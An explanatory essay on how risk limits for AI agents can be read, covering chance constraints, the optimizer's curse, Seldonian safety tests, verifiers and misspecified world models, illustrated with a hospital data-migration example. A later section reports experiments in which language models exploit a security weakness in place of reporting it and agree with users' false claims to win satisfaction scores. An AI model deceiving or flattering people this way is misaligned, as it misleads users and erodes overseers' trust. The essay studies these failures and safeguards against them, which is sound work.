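# Whose probability counts when an AI agent is told to keep risk below a threshold

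## What does a risk limit say, and whose probability could it mean?

A risk limit is an instruction that the probability of a specified harm must not exceed a threshold. An AI agent, meaning a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, might be told to "keep the chance of serious harm below 1%." This instruction sets the threshold and may make clear which harm is meant, but it leaves open who works out the probability and from what information. This matters because different assessors often get different answers.

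In mathematical form a risk limit is a chance constraint. The agent looks for the plan that

maximises reward, subject to P(harm given the plan) ≤ ε,

where ε is the threshold, 0.01 for a limit of 1%. The idea comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning in large organisations, where Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented it as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. It grew out of heating oil. With a colleague, Symonds, they were scheduling production and storage for Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose sales depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recalled that they first modelled the job as a game against nature, and found that the weather does not behave with "clairvoyant malevolence". Nor could the company promise to meet all demand, since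 it had already failed to several times. They wanted a rule that would hold almost always, and a chance constraint is such a rule.

Their planner started from a known probability distribution, so P meant the probability under that distribution. Charnes and colleagues wrote that a chance constraint "admits as many interpretations as does the probability operator", but they meant the choice between total and conditional probabilities, not whose probability it is. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, later described the need to know the distribution as a difficulty with the whole approach. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, observe that people who apply machine learning often don't know it.

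### World models, and how one can leave out the truth

To estimate P(harm given the plan), an agent needs a world model, which is some way of working out what the plan would lead to. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Chaining such predictions gives the consequences of a whole plan. The model may be an explicit simulator, but Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also counts the implicit knowledge that a language model picks up from text about events and their consequences. Zhu adds that a world model needs to capture only what is useful for prediction and decisions. For a risk limit, that includes at least whatever determines whether the harm occurs.

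A world model is misspecified when its set of hypotheses does not contain the true process. This is worse than being unsure which of several hypotheses is true, because an agent can hope to resolve that uncertainty, whereas with a misspecified model it can at best settle on the least wrong hypothesis. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) gives the example of a model that assumes one kind of random noise when the real noise produces extreme values more often. Even infinite data will not bring that model to the true distribution. Such a model may fit everyday observations well and be most wrong about rare extremes, which are the events a 1% limit is meant to control.

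Decision theory usually assumes that the correct model is among those considered. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call that assumption often questionable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reason to expect it to fail for any agent that acts in the real world. The agent is part of that world and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole. They note that if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, its probabilities may not be calibrated. For example, events to which it gives a 1% chance may happen 3% of the time.

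### Five readings of P

Take an agent that moves a hospital's patient records to new servers. The harm is the permanent loss of some records, and the limit is 1%. Plan A copies everything, checks the copies and only then wipes the old disks. It is slow and pays 10. Plan B wipes each disk as soon as a copy exists, finishes early and pays 15. The true risk is 0.5% for plan A and 3% for plan B. But the agent computes 0.8% for plan B, because every hypothesis in its world model treats disk failures as independent of one another, whereas in this building the disks share a power supply and sometimes fail together. More data on how often single disks fail would not put that right. (All these figures, and those that follow for the two plans, are illustrative.)

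Whether the agent may choose plan B depends on what "probability" means in the risk limit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) advises against looking for a single meaning of the word, and lists relative frequency and personal belief among several distinct concepts. Five readings matter for a risk limit.

If the limit refers to a frequency in the world, it means that at most one in a hundred runs of a plan like B may end in lost records. This is presumably what the hospital cares about. Someone has to estimate that frequency from past cases, and must first decide whether to count all server migrations, only those with this make of disk, or only those in buildings with a single power supply. Each choice may give a different figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out a circularity in it, since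 the right class depends on all the relevant evidence, and it is unclear what counts as relevant without an appeal to probabilities.

A frequency can also be exact but count the wrong thing. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) train language models under a chance constraint. In this constraint, P is the share of examples in a safety dataset on which training makes the model worse by more than a set amount, and they allow it to be at most 5%. They argue that limiting the average would not be enough, because many easy examples can hide a few bad failures. Anyone with the model and the 5,000 examples can compute this P, but users will type prompts that aren't in the dataset.

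The agent's own belief is much easier to obtain. The agent can compute it for any plan when it chooses, including plans nobody has tried, so it is the natural default. A self-checked limit is one that counts as met when the risk estimated by the agent's own world model is below the threshold. Plan B passes such a limit because its estimated risk is 0.8%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found that current language models can predict the consequences of actions fairly accurately overall and still miss many of the risky cases, especially when predicting further ahead.

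The probability could also be that of the agent's designers, who can consult experts and take their time. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) favor explicit world models partly because they expose the designers' assumptions to outside audit, but warn that those assumptions may hold only part of the time. Thomas and colleagues also want designers to take responsibility, since an algorithm's user may not be an expert in statistics. But designers have to judge the risk before the agent comes up with its plans. If they approved "server migrations" as a class and put the risk at 0.6%, that figure would apply to both plan A and plan B, so plan B would also be acceptable on the designers' reading.

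A verifier is a procedure, possibly separate from the agent, that decides whether a plan meets the risk limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm while the agent is running and rejects any action for which the bound is too high. A verifier can therefore evaluate plan B itself, which the designers never saw. But it needs its own world model, and as Dalrymple and colleagues make clear, its guarantees are relative to that model. Suppose the model includes shared power supplies but underestimates how often they fail, so the verifier puts plan B's risk at 1.4%. That is less than half the true risk but still above the limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the limit had been 2%, it would have approved it.

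The remaining reading takes the highest probability of harm in a set of estimates. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its estimates, the others can outweigh the correct one. With nine members at 0.5% and one at 4%, the average is 0.85%, and plan B passes. If the committee uses its highest estimate instead, the result cannot be lower than the correct one. Nemirovski and Shapiro treat a mathematical version of this, a chance constraint that must hold for every distribution in a given set (an ambiguity set; philosophers who use sets of probabilities to represent belief call them credal sets). Anyone who has the set can in principle compute the maximum, though the search may be hard. If the set leaves out the true distribution, even its highest value may be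 too low, and if the set is very broad, no plan will pass. Charnes and Cooper had excluded a malevolent opponent from their model, and this reading in effect brings one back, but limits it to a set that somebody has to choose.

| Reading of P | Who can compute it | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B allowed at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the world | Nobody directly; records give estimates | 0.5% | 3% | No |
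| Agent's belief | The agent, for any plan | 0.4% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Designers' belief | The designers, in advance | 0.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Verifier's estimate | The verifier, when a plan comes up | 0.7% | 1.4% | No |
| Highest value in a set | Whoever has the set | 0.9% | 4% | No |

All five readings allow plan A, so an agent that only met plans like A would never reveal the ambiguity. It appears when the limit keeps the agent from a plan with a higher reward. The set can also make the agent too cautious: if widening it adds a member that gives plan A a risk of 1.1%, the agent may do nothing at all.

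### One action or a whole lifetime

Even when everyone agrees whose probability counts, it may be unclear whether the limit applies to each action or to everything the agent ever does. If each action carries a 0.1% risk of harm and the agent takes 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A hundred migrations by plan A, each well within the 1% limit, give a 39% chance that some records disappear, and a hundred by plan B give a 95% chance.

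To keep the total risk of 1,000 independent actions over a lifetime below 1%, an agent must keep the risk of each action to about 1 in 100,000. The total also depends on how the risks are related. Suppose each of the 1,000 actions has a 0.1% risk. If the same hidden fault would spoil all of them or none, the total risk is only 0.1%. If at most one of them can cause harm, the risks add up to 100%. An agent can therefore be right about the risk of each action and still be badly wrong about the total. A lifetime limit is a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that any requirement fails. Charnes and colleagues distinguished joint constraints from individual ones, which each cover a single requirement.

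Errors in the world model accumulate in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that provably meets its safety specification according to a model that has a small chance of being wrong at each step. If that chance is 0.1% per step and there are 1,000 steps, the proof supports only about 37% confidence that the plan is safe in the real world.

### Risk, confidence and the cost of trials

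"We are 95% confident that the risk is below 1%" contains two probabilities. The 1% is a limit on the risk of running the plan, and the 95% is how often data of this kind would lead to a correct conclusion. Thomas and colleagues keep the two separate in an experiment that predicts university grades for 43,303 students. They require the algorithm to have about a 95% probability of returning a predictor whose average errors for men and women differ by no more than 0.05 grade points. The 95% limits the chance that unlucky data produce a predictor that breaks the 0.05 limit on its behaviour.

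An instruction that gives only the 1% limit doesn't specify how sure the agent must be that a plan meets it, and whether the plan is allowed can depend on that. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a plan has a 0.5% risk of harm, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is 20%. It can truthfully report 95% confidence that the plan meets the limit, but its overall probability of harm, averaged over both possibilities, is almost 1.5%.

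Showing by trial that a plan's risk is below a small threshold takes a great many trials. If the true risk is ε, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − ε)^n. To be 95% confident that the risk is below ε after a run without failures, that chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/ε trials (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). A limit of 1% takes 299 trials, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and the one chance in 100,000 needed to meet the lifetime limit takes about 300,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is about 63%, and 95% would take three million miles. They add that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive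 around such cars once they are used to them.

Unless the hospital uses dummy records, the trials themselves can do the harm it wants to avoid, since plan B would lose records about nine times in 299 test runs. Plan A would probably fail the test too, even though its risk is within the limit, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a loss. These figures are for testing one fixed plan. When a program searches through many plans for the best one that passes the sampled cases, it can find a plan that passes by luck, so it needs more samples. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a formula that gives 285,063 samples for a plan with 200 adjustable quantities, a risk limit of 1% and 99% confidence.

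Samples on that scale are easy to get only in simulation, and a simulation has to draw them from some world model. If it uses the agent's model, hundreds of thousands of simulated migrations will only reproduce, more and more precisely, the agent's own estimate that plan B has a risk of 0.8%.

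## Why is it not enough for the agent to check its own best estimate?

An agent can break its risk limit most of the time even if its world model is sound and its estimates are right on average. This happens because the agent searches for a good plan by comparing many and keeping those that look safe, so it tends to keep plans whose risk it has underestimated.

Suppose an agent has a risk limit of 1% and twenty plans for a job, each with a true risk of 2% that the agent doesn't know. It tries each plan 200 times and approves those that fail at most twice, because their estimated risk is then at most 1%. A plan with a 2% risk has a 1.8% chance of no failures in 200 runs (0.98^200), a 7.2% chance of exactly one and a 14.6% chance of exactly two, so the agent approves it about 24% of the time. The chance that the agent rejects all twenty is 0.765^20, or about 0.5%. It therefore approves at least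 one unsafe plan about 99.5% of the time, and approves nearly five on average.

None of these estimates is biased. If the agent repeated the trials many times, each plan's measured failure rate would average 2%. But the plans that pass have an average measured rate of only 0.77%, and the plan with the fewest failures averages 0.43%.

More trials per plan help, but the benefit disappears if the agent searches through enough plans. With 2,000 runs per plan and at most 20 failures allowed, the chance that any of the twenty plans passes is below 1%. If the agent generated 10,000 such plans, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that passes.

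### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and recommend the highest. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. A decision maker who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. Smith and Winkler suggest that such disappointments may be one reason why decision makers are sceptical of analyses. An agent under a risk limit looks for low estimates of harm instead of high estimates of value, so the options it picks tend to cause more harm than it estimated.

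The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the option with the best estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation behind their original figures and upheld this finding. It is less reassuring under a risk limit, because the agent picks the plan with the highest reward among those that pass, rather than the plan with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose that ten of the twenty plans have a risk of only 0.5%, and that the ten with a 2% risk pay more. At least one of the risky plans passes about 93% of the time, and the agent then takes a risky plan, even though about nine safe plans have usually passed as well.

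Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post whose author published a similar analysis a year after theirs, notes that both papers used hierarchical models. These use data from a whole group of options to determine how much to adjust an estimate that stands out. Suppose experience with plans of this kind carries as much weight as 1,000 trials with 20 failures. A plan that fails once in its own 200 trials then has an estimated failure rate of 21 in 1,200, or 1.75%, and the agent rejects it.

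This adjustment works only if the starting belief is accurate. An agent whose starting belief is equivalent to having seen 5 failures in 1,000 trials would approve any plan with up to 7 failures in 200 trials, so a plan with a 2% risk would pass about 95% of the time. The adjustment would then do far more harm than using the raw estimates.

### A limit on the agent's belief

The same difficulty appears in machine learning, where an algorithm searches a set Θ of possible solutions, such as plans or neural network settings. Some of these solutions are safe, which can mean that their risk is below a threshold. Thomas and colleagues considered two ways of requiring safety before choosing a third.

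The first version of the requirement was that the chosen solution be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 5%. But a given solution either is safe or isn't, so this probability is always 0 or 1. The requirement therefore amounts to "choose a safe solution", but nobody knows which solutions are safe.

Their second attempt puts the limit on the algorithm's belief:

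B(the solution is safe, given the data) ≥ 1 − δ,

where B is some measure of how strongly the data support the solution's safety. This is a self-checked limit with a confidence level. Thomas and colleagues object that the set of permitted solutions now depends on which data happen to turn up, whereas the designer's goals don't. Their more serious objection is that the algorithm may return an unsafe solution with a probability as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of solutions.

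Suppose every solution in Θ is unsafe, and each has a probability δ of looking safe in the data. The chance that at least one looks safe is at most the sum of the separate chances, δ|Θ| (Boole's inequality), and it equals that sum if no data set makes two of them look safe at once. With twenty solutions and δ at 5%, the chance in that worst case is 100%. It is 64% if the errors are independent, and 5% if the same data make all twenty look safe.

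The worst case thus overstates the danger when many solutions are nearly alike, such as neural networks with almost the same settings. The worst case also requires unsafe solutions to score well, but they often do. Thomas and colleagues give a synthetic example in which an algorithm predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. Even with unlimited data, the most accurate straight line favors one group of applicants over another by 0.67 points on a scale from roughly −3 to 3, even though it doesn't use the applicants' group.

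The argument also depends on how the agent measures belief. It applies to likelihoods and standard confidence bounds, but not to a Bayesian agent with an accurate starting belief. If such an agent is always at least 95% sure that the solution it picks is safe, it will be right at least 95% of the time on average, however many solutions it has searched. This helps little if the agent's world model leaves out the true process, because then no starting belief within that model is accurate.

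### A limit on what the algorithm returns

In the formulation that Thomas and colleagues adopted, the designer looks for an algorithm a that

maximises f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here f measures how good the algorithm is, D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g is a measure of bad behavior that is above zero when the solution is unsafe. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Only the data are random in this formula. If the algorithm were run on many randomly drawn data sets, it would return an unsafe solution in at most a fraction δ of the runs. The probability is therefore a frequency in the world, not the agent's belief, and the designer has to guarantee the bound before the algorithm sees any data.

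Their regression algorithm does this with a safety test on held-out data, meaning data that play no part in choosing the solution. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm splits the data into 20% for the search and 80% for the test.
2. Using only the first part, it picks a single candidate that scores well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Using only the second part, it computes an upper bound on the candidate's bad behavior that holds with probability 1 − δ.
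4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The number of solutions no longer matters, because the algorithm tests only one of them and the test data did not influence the choice. The guarantee holds however the algorithm found its candidate, so the same test could check a plan from a language model that can write many variations.

With the twenty plans, a fresh test makes a large difference if its pass mark is strict enough. The last row of the table shows an alternative that uses no held-out data. It divides the permitted 5% error equally among the twenty plans, so each plan needs a much stricter check.

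| Procedure | Total runs | Chance of approving a plan if all risks are 2% | Chance if all risks are just over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 runs of each plan, at most 2 failures | 4,000 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| First check as above, then 200 fresh runs of the chosen plan, at most 2 failures | 4,200 | 23% | 68% |
| First check as above, then 299 fresh runs of the chosen plan, no failures | 4,299 | 0.2% | 5% |
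| 597 runs of each plan, no failures | 11,940 | 0.01% | 5% |

The agent can use the held-out data only once. If its candidate fails and it keeps submitting new ones to the same test, the selection effect returns. The guarantee also doesn't mean that an approved plan is 95% likely to be safe. Every plan in the table breaks the limit, so every approval is a mistake, and a Seldonian procedure only makes such approvals rare.

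### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues also tested their approach on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Patients inject insulin before meals, using a dose formula based on their blood sugar, the size of the meal and two personal settings, which a doctor estimates and adjusts every three to six months. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar), and severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality. A program that tuned the settings could help patients who rarely see a specialist, but it could also make such episodes more common.

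In the experiment, the doctor specifies a range for each setting, and each day's doses use a pair of values drawn at random from these ranges. The ranges include some dangerous values. The algorithm uses the resulting records to evaluate 27 narrower choices, each covering a quarter of the original area, and either returns one of them or leaves the doctor's ranges in place. With 95% probability, it must not return a choice that makes low blood sugar more prevalent than under the doctor's ranges. The researchers note that using a fixed ceiling instead would need only a small change. Because there were so few candidates, they didn't hold out any data. They divided the 5% chance of violating this limit among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's ranges, or about 0.18% each.

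The algorithm with the limit was tested in 200 trials on a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, and compared with a similar algorithm without the limit. The comparison algorithm's reward function penalised low blood sugar, yet it often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common. The algorithm with the limit never did. It began to return new settings frequently after 100 to 150 days of data, and almost always did with about 180 days. The comparison algorithm was already harmless at least 95% of the time from about day 75, so the guarantee caused a delay of 25 to 75 days.

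Even an inaccurate world model may have a modest use in reducing noise. For this purpose, the algorithm also used a second simulated patient, who responds much like the first but not identically. The best settings for the second patient cause frequent hypoglycemia, so a program that chose settings by this model alone would do harm. Thomas and colleagues used the model only as a control variate. Roughly, the algorithm subtracts the model's prediction for each day and adds back the model's average, so that the model's errors cancel out. Without the control variate, the algorithm sometimes returned harmful settings, though in far fewer than 5% of trials.

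The evidence comes from a single virtual patient, and seeing no failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) reported similar results in the version published in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, with safe improvements after one to five months of data. They cautioned against using either algorithm directly in clinical practice.

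They also added an algorithm that predicts whether students' grades will exceed a set level, and tested it under five definitions of fairness. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, though they were sometimes less accurate and often returned no solution when data were scarce. In the same year Metevier and colleagues extended the approach to contextual bandits, according to the publication list on UMass' *Safe and fair machine learning*. In these problems a program chooses one action for each case, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, and learns only how that action turned out.

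### What a held-out test assumes and costs

A held-out test protects against luck in the search, but its guarantee covers only the process that produced the test data. Suppose the hospital tests plan B on servers that each have their own power supply. The disks there fail independently, so plan B will pass with enough runs, but it will still lose records 3% of the time in the hospital's own building. For the guarantee to hold, the test data must come from the conditions in which the agent will act, and those conditions must not change much afterwards.

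Such checks can require a lot of data. In the synthetic résumé example, the strictly Seldonian algorithm needed around 500,000 data points before it returned a solution more often than not. It relied on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that is very cautious because it holds for almost any distribution. For a risk limit of 1%, this inequality would require 14,979 runs without a failure. The exact calculation, which is possible when each run either fails or succeeds, requires only 299. Thomas and colleagues therefore also offer "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximations such as Student's t-test. One of these needed only about 1,500 data points and still kept its error rate below 5%. But its guarantee is approximate, and they warn that users may not know which false assumptions such an algorithm makes. This is a concern for rare harms, because when the data contain no failures, a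 t-test finds no variation and puts the upper bound on the risk at zero.

The other drawback is that the agent would refuse plans, including safe ones such as plan A, which would usually fail the test of 299 clean runs. Plan A would pass a test of 2,000 runs that allows up to 12 failures about four times in five, while a plan with a 1% risk would pass less than 4% of the time. But plan A would lose records about ten times during those 2,000 runs.

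An algorithm that always refuses meets any limit, so the designer must also reward it for finding solutions. Refusing is acceptable when there is something to fall back on, such as the doctor's original settings or the hospital's old servers. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not be viable when some decision has to be made. If an agent has already wiped half the disks when its next step fails the test, it may have no safe option left, and stopping could be as harmful as going on.

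## Can experience correct an agent whose model leaves out the truth?

An agent that does the same kind of job for months can correct its world model by seeing how its plans turn out, if one of its hypotheses is true and the data distinguish that hypothesis from the others. If the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true, experience can only lead the agent to the least wrong one, and which one that is depends on how we measure closeness to the truth.

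The measure of closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution over outcomes y and q is the distribution according to a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q gives too little probability to things that happen.

Suppose the hospital's agent has only two hypotheses about plan B and initially considers them equally likely. The first treats disk failures as independent. The second includes the shared power supply and gives the exact risk of losing records, but greatly overestimates how often a migration finishes late.

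| Outcome | Truth | Independent disks | Shared power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 67% | 69.2% | 52% |
| Late | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Records lost | 3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.018 | 0.048 |

In a typical run of 100 migrations, 67 finish on time, 30 finish late and 3 lose records. The three losses favor the shared-power hypothesis by a factor of about 53, but the other 97 migrations favor the independent-disks hypothesis by a factor of more than 1,000. The independent-disks hypothesis is therefore ahead by about 20 to 1. After 300 typical migrations, its lead is about 8,500 to 1. By then the agent is almost certain that the risk is 0.8%, even though it has lost records nine times.

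*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the general argument, which goes back to a 1966 result by the statistician Berk. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by some factor. Over many observations, the average logarithm of this factor approaches the difference between the two divergences, which is 0.03 in the example. The odds in favor of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially, even if it is far from the truth.

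Rare harms have little effect on which hypothesis the agent comes to favor, because the divergence weights each outcome by its true probability. Understating the probability of a 1-in-1,000 harm tenfold adds about 0.0014 to the divergence, the same as an error of less than three percentage points on an outcome that happens half the time. A single occurrence of the harm eliminates any hypothesis that had ruled it out completely, but a hypothesis that only puts the risk much too low can survive many occurrences.

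The trouble in the example arises because the agent's hypotheses tie the rare event to the common ones. If the agent could adjust its estimate of losses separately from its estimate of delays, it would learn the 3%.

### The agent's actions choose its data

So far the data have arrived regardless of what the agent believed. Usually its beliefs affect what it does, and what it does affects what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo worked out where this loop can come to rest. For each hypothesis, they take its divergence from the truth for every action and average these, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of actions that is optimal for an agent who believes only in hypotheses with the lowest weighted average. They proved that if a learning agent's behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium, though it may never settle. (Their learners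 look only at the current period's payoff, which also varies slightly at random.)

An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis isn't penalized for errors about that action. A belief that risk is low can therefore be self-confirming. Suppose the hospital's agent can audit the copies after each migration, which costs 0.5 and reveals any lost records in time to recover them. Without an audit, a loss costs 40 and is discovered only years later. Auditing is worthwhile if the risk is above 1.25% (0.5/40). The agent believes the risk is 0.8%, so it skips the audit, sees no losses and has no reason to change its mind.

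If one of the agent's hypotheses is close to the true 3%, a few hundred compulsory audits would free it from this trap. But if all its hypotheses put the risk at 1% or less, the audits can raise its estimate to at most 1%. That is still below 1.25%, so it would stop auditing as soon as it was allowed to.

A false belief can confirm itself even when the agent sees every result. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first attempt and then watches a second. The two attempts are independent, so a student who did badly the first time usually does better the second time, and one who did well usually does worse. The instructor doesn't know this, and because he mostly criticises after poor attempts and praises after good ones, he concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. In equilibrium he criticises even some students who did better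 than average, and he would criticise everybody if being unfair had no downside for him.

In another of their examples, the agent never settles on one action. A seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units, or charge 10 and sell 2 units. Its model underestimates how steeply demand falls as the price rises. When it charges 2, it comes to believe that it could sell 10 units at a price of 10, so it tries the higher price, sells very little and goes back. In equilibrium it charges the wrong price once in 36 times. A shop can tolerate that error rate, but it might not be tolerable for an agent to return to a dangerous plan once in every 36 jobs.

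A false model doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who face a progressive income tax. One mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on her next dollar, and works too much. The other wrongly believes that the rate on each extra dollar is the same at every income. But he learns from experience the correct rate at the income he earns, so he works exactly the right amount.

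### Epistemic traps

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. It uses a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, which covers every action that could persist, including as part of an endless cycle. To find these actions, one starts with all actions and repeatedly removes any that the agent could not justify with any belief it could learn from the remaining ones.

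Their main model concerns an agent that can either act honestly for a sure payoff or deceive. Deception pays more if it succeeds and much less if somebody catches it. The agent is indifferent between the two when the risk of being caught equals a critical level:

critical risk = (payoff from success − honest payoff) / (payoff from success − payoff when caught).

With payoffs of 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for being caught, the critical risk is 90/200, or 45%. The agent can only hold beliefs about this risk that lie within a certain interval. If it deceives, experience moves its belief to the point in the interval nearest to the true risk. If it never deceives, every belief in the interval remains possible. Xu and colleagues assume that the true risk is above the critical level, so honesty is the better choice, and distinguish three cases:

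- If the whole interval is below the critical level, the agent always deceives. However often it is caught, its belief can only rise to the top of the interval. The hospital agent that can't believe in a risk above 1% is in the same position.
- If the interval includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium but a fragile one. An honest agent gathers no evidence about the risk of deceiving, so an optimistic belief would fit its experience equally well and could lead it to deceive.
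- If the whole interval is above the critical level, the agent is always honest.

The second case can arise even when the interval contains the true risk. Honesty is fragile in that case because the agent lacks data, and it would be fragile even if the agent's model were correctly specified.

To test the model, Xu and colleagues had language models play a game in which they chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with the payoffs given above. They used one model from each of six families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5), three of them small or fast versions. They used three prompts meant to produce the three cases, and varied the true risk of detection from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt showed the last 10 results. The researchers repeated each condition 10 times and measured how often the language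 models chose to exploit the weakness in the last 20 rounds.

| Agent | Risk estimate set by the prompt | How often it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Below 10% | Nearly always, even when detection was certain |
| Conflicted | Observed frequency, but kept between 10% and 60% | Less often as the risk rose, but often still sometimes above 45% |
| Pessimistic | Above 90% | Almost never, even when detection was impossible |

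The results match the theory, but the prompts nearly guaranteed this. According to its prompt, the overconfident agent would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt included "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the agent's goal as well as its belief. A model that followed its instructions would produce the same results, whatever it represented internally about the risk. The short memory may also explain part of the conflicted agent's behavior, because after ten honest rounds its prompt no longer contains evidence about detection.

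Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed, but changing them would have distinguished the agent's beliefs about risk from its obedience to the instruction to put safety first. If success paid 2,100 instead of 100, the critical risk would be 95%. An agent that put the risk at 91% and maximised its expected payoff would then exploit the weakness, while one obeying the instruction would still report it.

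Their other experiment let the model form its own beliefs. A user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model could agree or correct the user. It was told to maximise a satisfaction score, which was either 1 or 0, and the chance of scoring 1 depended on its choice. The theory assumes that the agent wrongly believes the chance of scoring 1 by agreeing and the chance of scoring 1 by correcting add up to 100%. Suppose agreeing scores 1 60% of the time and correcting does so 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees will infer that correcting works only 40% of the time, and will keep agreeing. It reliably learns to correct users only if correcting scores 1 more than half the time and agreeing does so less than half the time.

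The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, and the results matched the predicted pattern. When correcting was usually rewarded and agreeing usually wasn't, the median rate of agreement was near zero. In the opposite case, the models nearly always agreed. When both were usually rewarded, results varied widely between runs, and when neither was, the models switched between correcting and agreeing most often.

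This is better evidence about how the models learn, but their choices alone still don't show that they held the assumed false belief. An agent with no world model would show the same pattern if it repeated an action that had mostly worked recently and switched otherwise.

### Building in pessimism

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should make it impossible for an agent to hold optimistic beliefs about danger. For example, developers could build a separate risk-assessing module that cannot output a probability below some floor. The paper also suggests adding more examples of failure and caution to the training data, or removing the internal circuits that represent low risk, if researchers can find them. In the paper's model, ruling out optimistic beliefs works whatever the true risk is, which is an advantage because the designers may know as little about the true process as the agent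 does.

However, the floor has to be above the critical level, which depends on the payoffs. A floor of 90% is more than enough when success is worth 100, but not when it is worth 2,100. An agent under a risk limit doesn't have this problem, because its limit stays at 1% whatever the payoff. But a floor above 1% for all server migrations would block plan A along with plan B. To block only plan B, the designers would need to know in advance which plans are dangerous, which is what they wanted the agent to work out.

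In the model, the honest action is also assumed to have no risk, so pessimism always leads the agent to a safe choice. If every option were risky, equal pessimism about all of them would not help the agent choose. Pessimism seems better suited to decisions about whether to deceive, because the honest alternative is usually available and few people would mind if the agent missed a chance to deceive safely.

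### Decision rules that allow for an omitted truth

Instead of building in a particular false belief, designers could have the agent allow for the possibility that all its hypotheses are false. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule for this. They call hypotheses with a scientific or other substantive motivation "structured models", and surround them with a "protective belt" of other distributions that have no such motivation. The agent values a plan at

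the minimum over all distributions p of [expected utility under p + λ × divergence of p from the nearest structured model].

In the most tractable version of the rule, the agent looks for a distribution that makes the plan turn out badly, but a distribution counts less the further it is from the structured models. The parameter λ sets how strongly distance reduces a distribution's influence, so a small λ means a strong fear of misspecification. If λ is infinite, only the structured models count, and the agent judges the plan by the one under which it does worst, which is called maxmin expected utility.

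Suppose losing records costs 400, and the agent has a single structured model, which puts the risk at 0.4% for plan A and 0.8% for plan B. If the agent trusts the model fully, it values plan A at 8.4 and plan B at 11.8, so it chooses plan B. But the true risks are 0.5% and 3%, which make plan A worth 8 and plan B worth 3. With λ at 150, the rule values plan A at 2.2 and plan B at −0.3, so the agent correctly chooses plan A. With λ at 300, the values are 6.7 and 8.4, and it chooses plan B again. The theory treats λ as reflecting the decision maker's attitude, so it doesn't determine which value the hospital should use.

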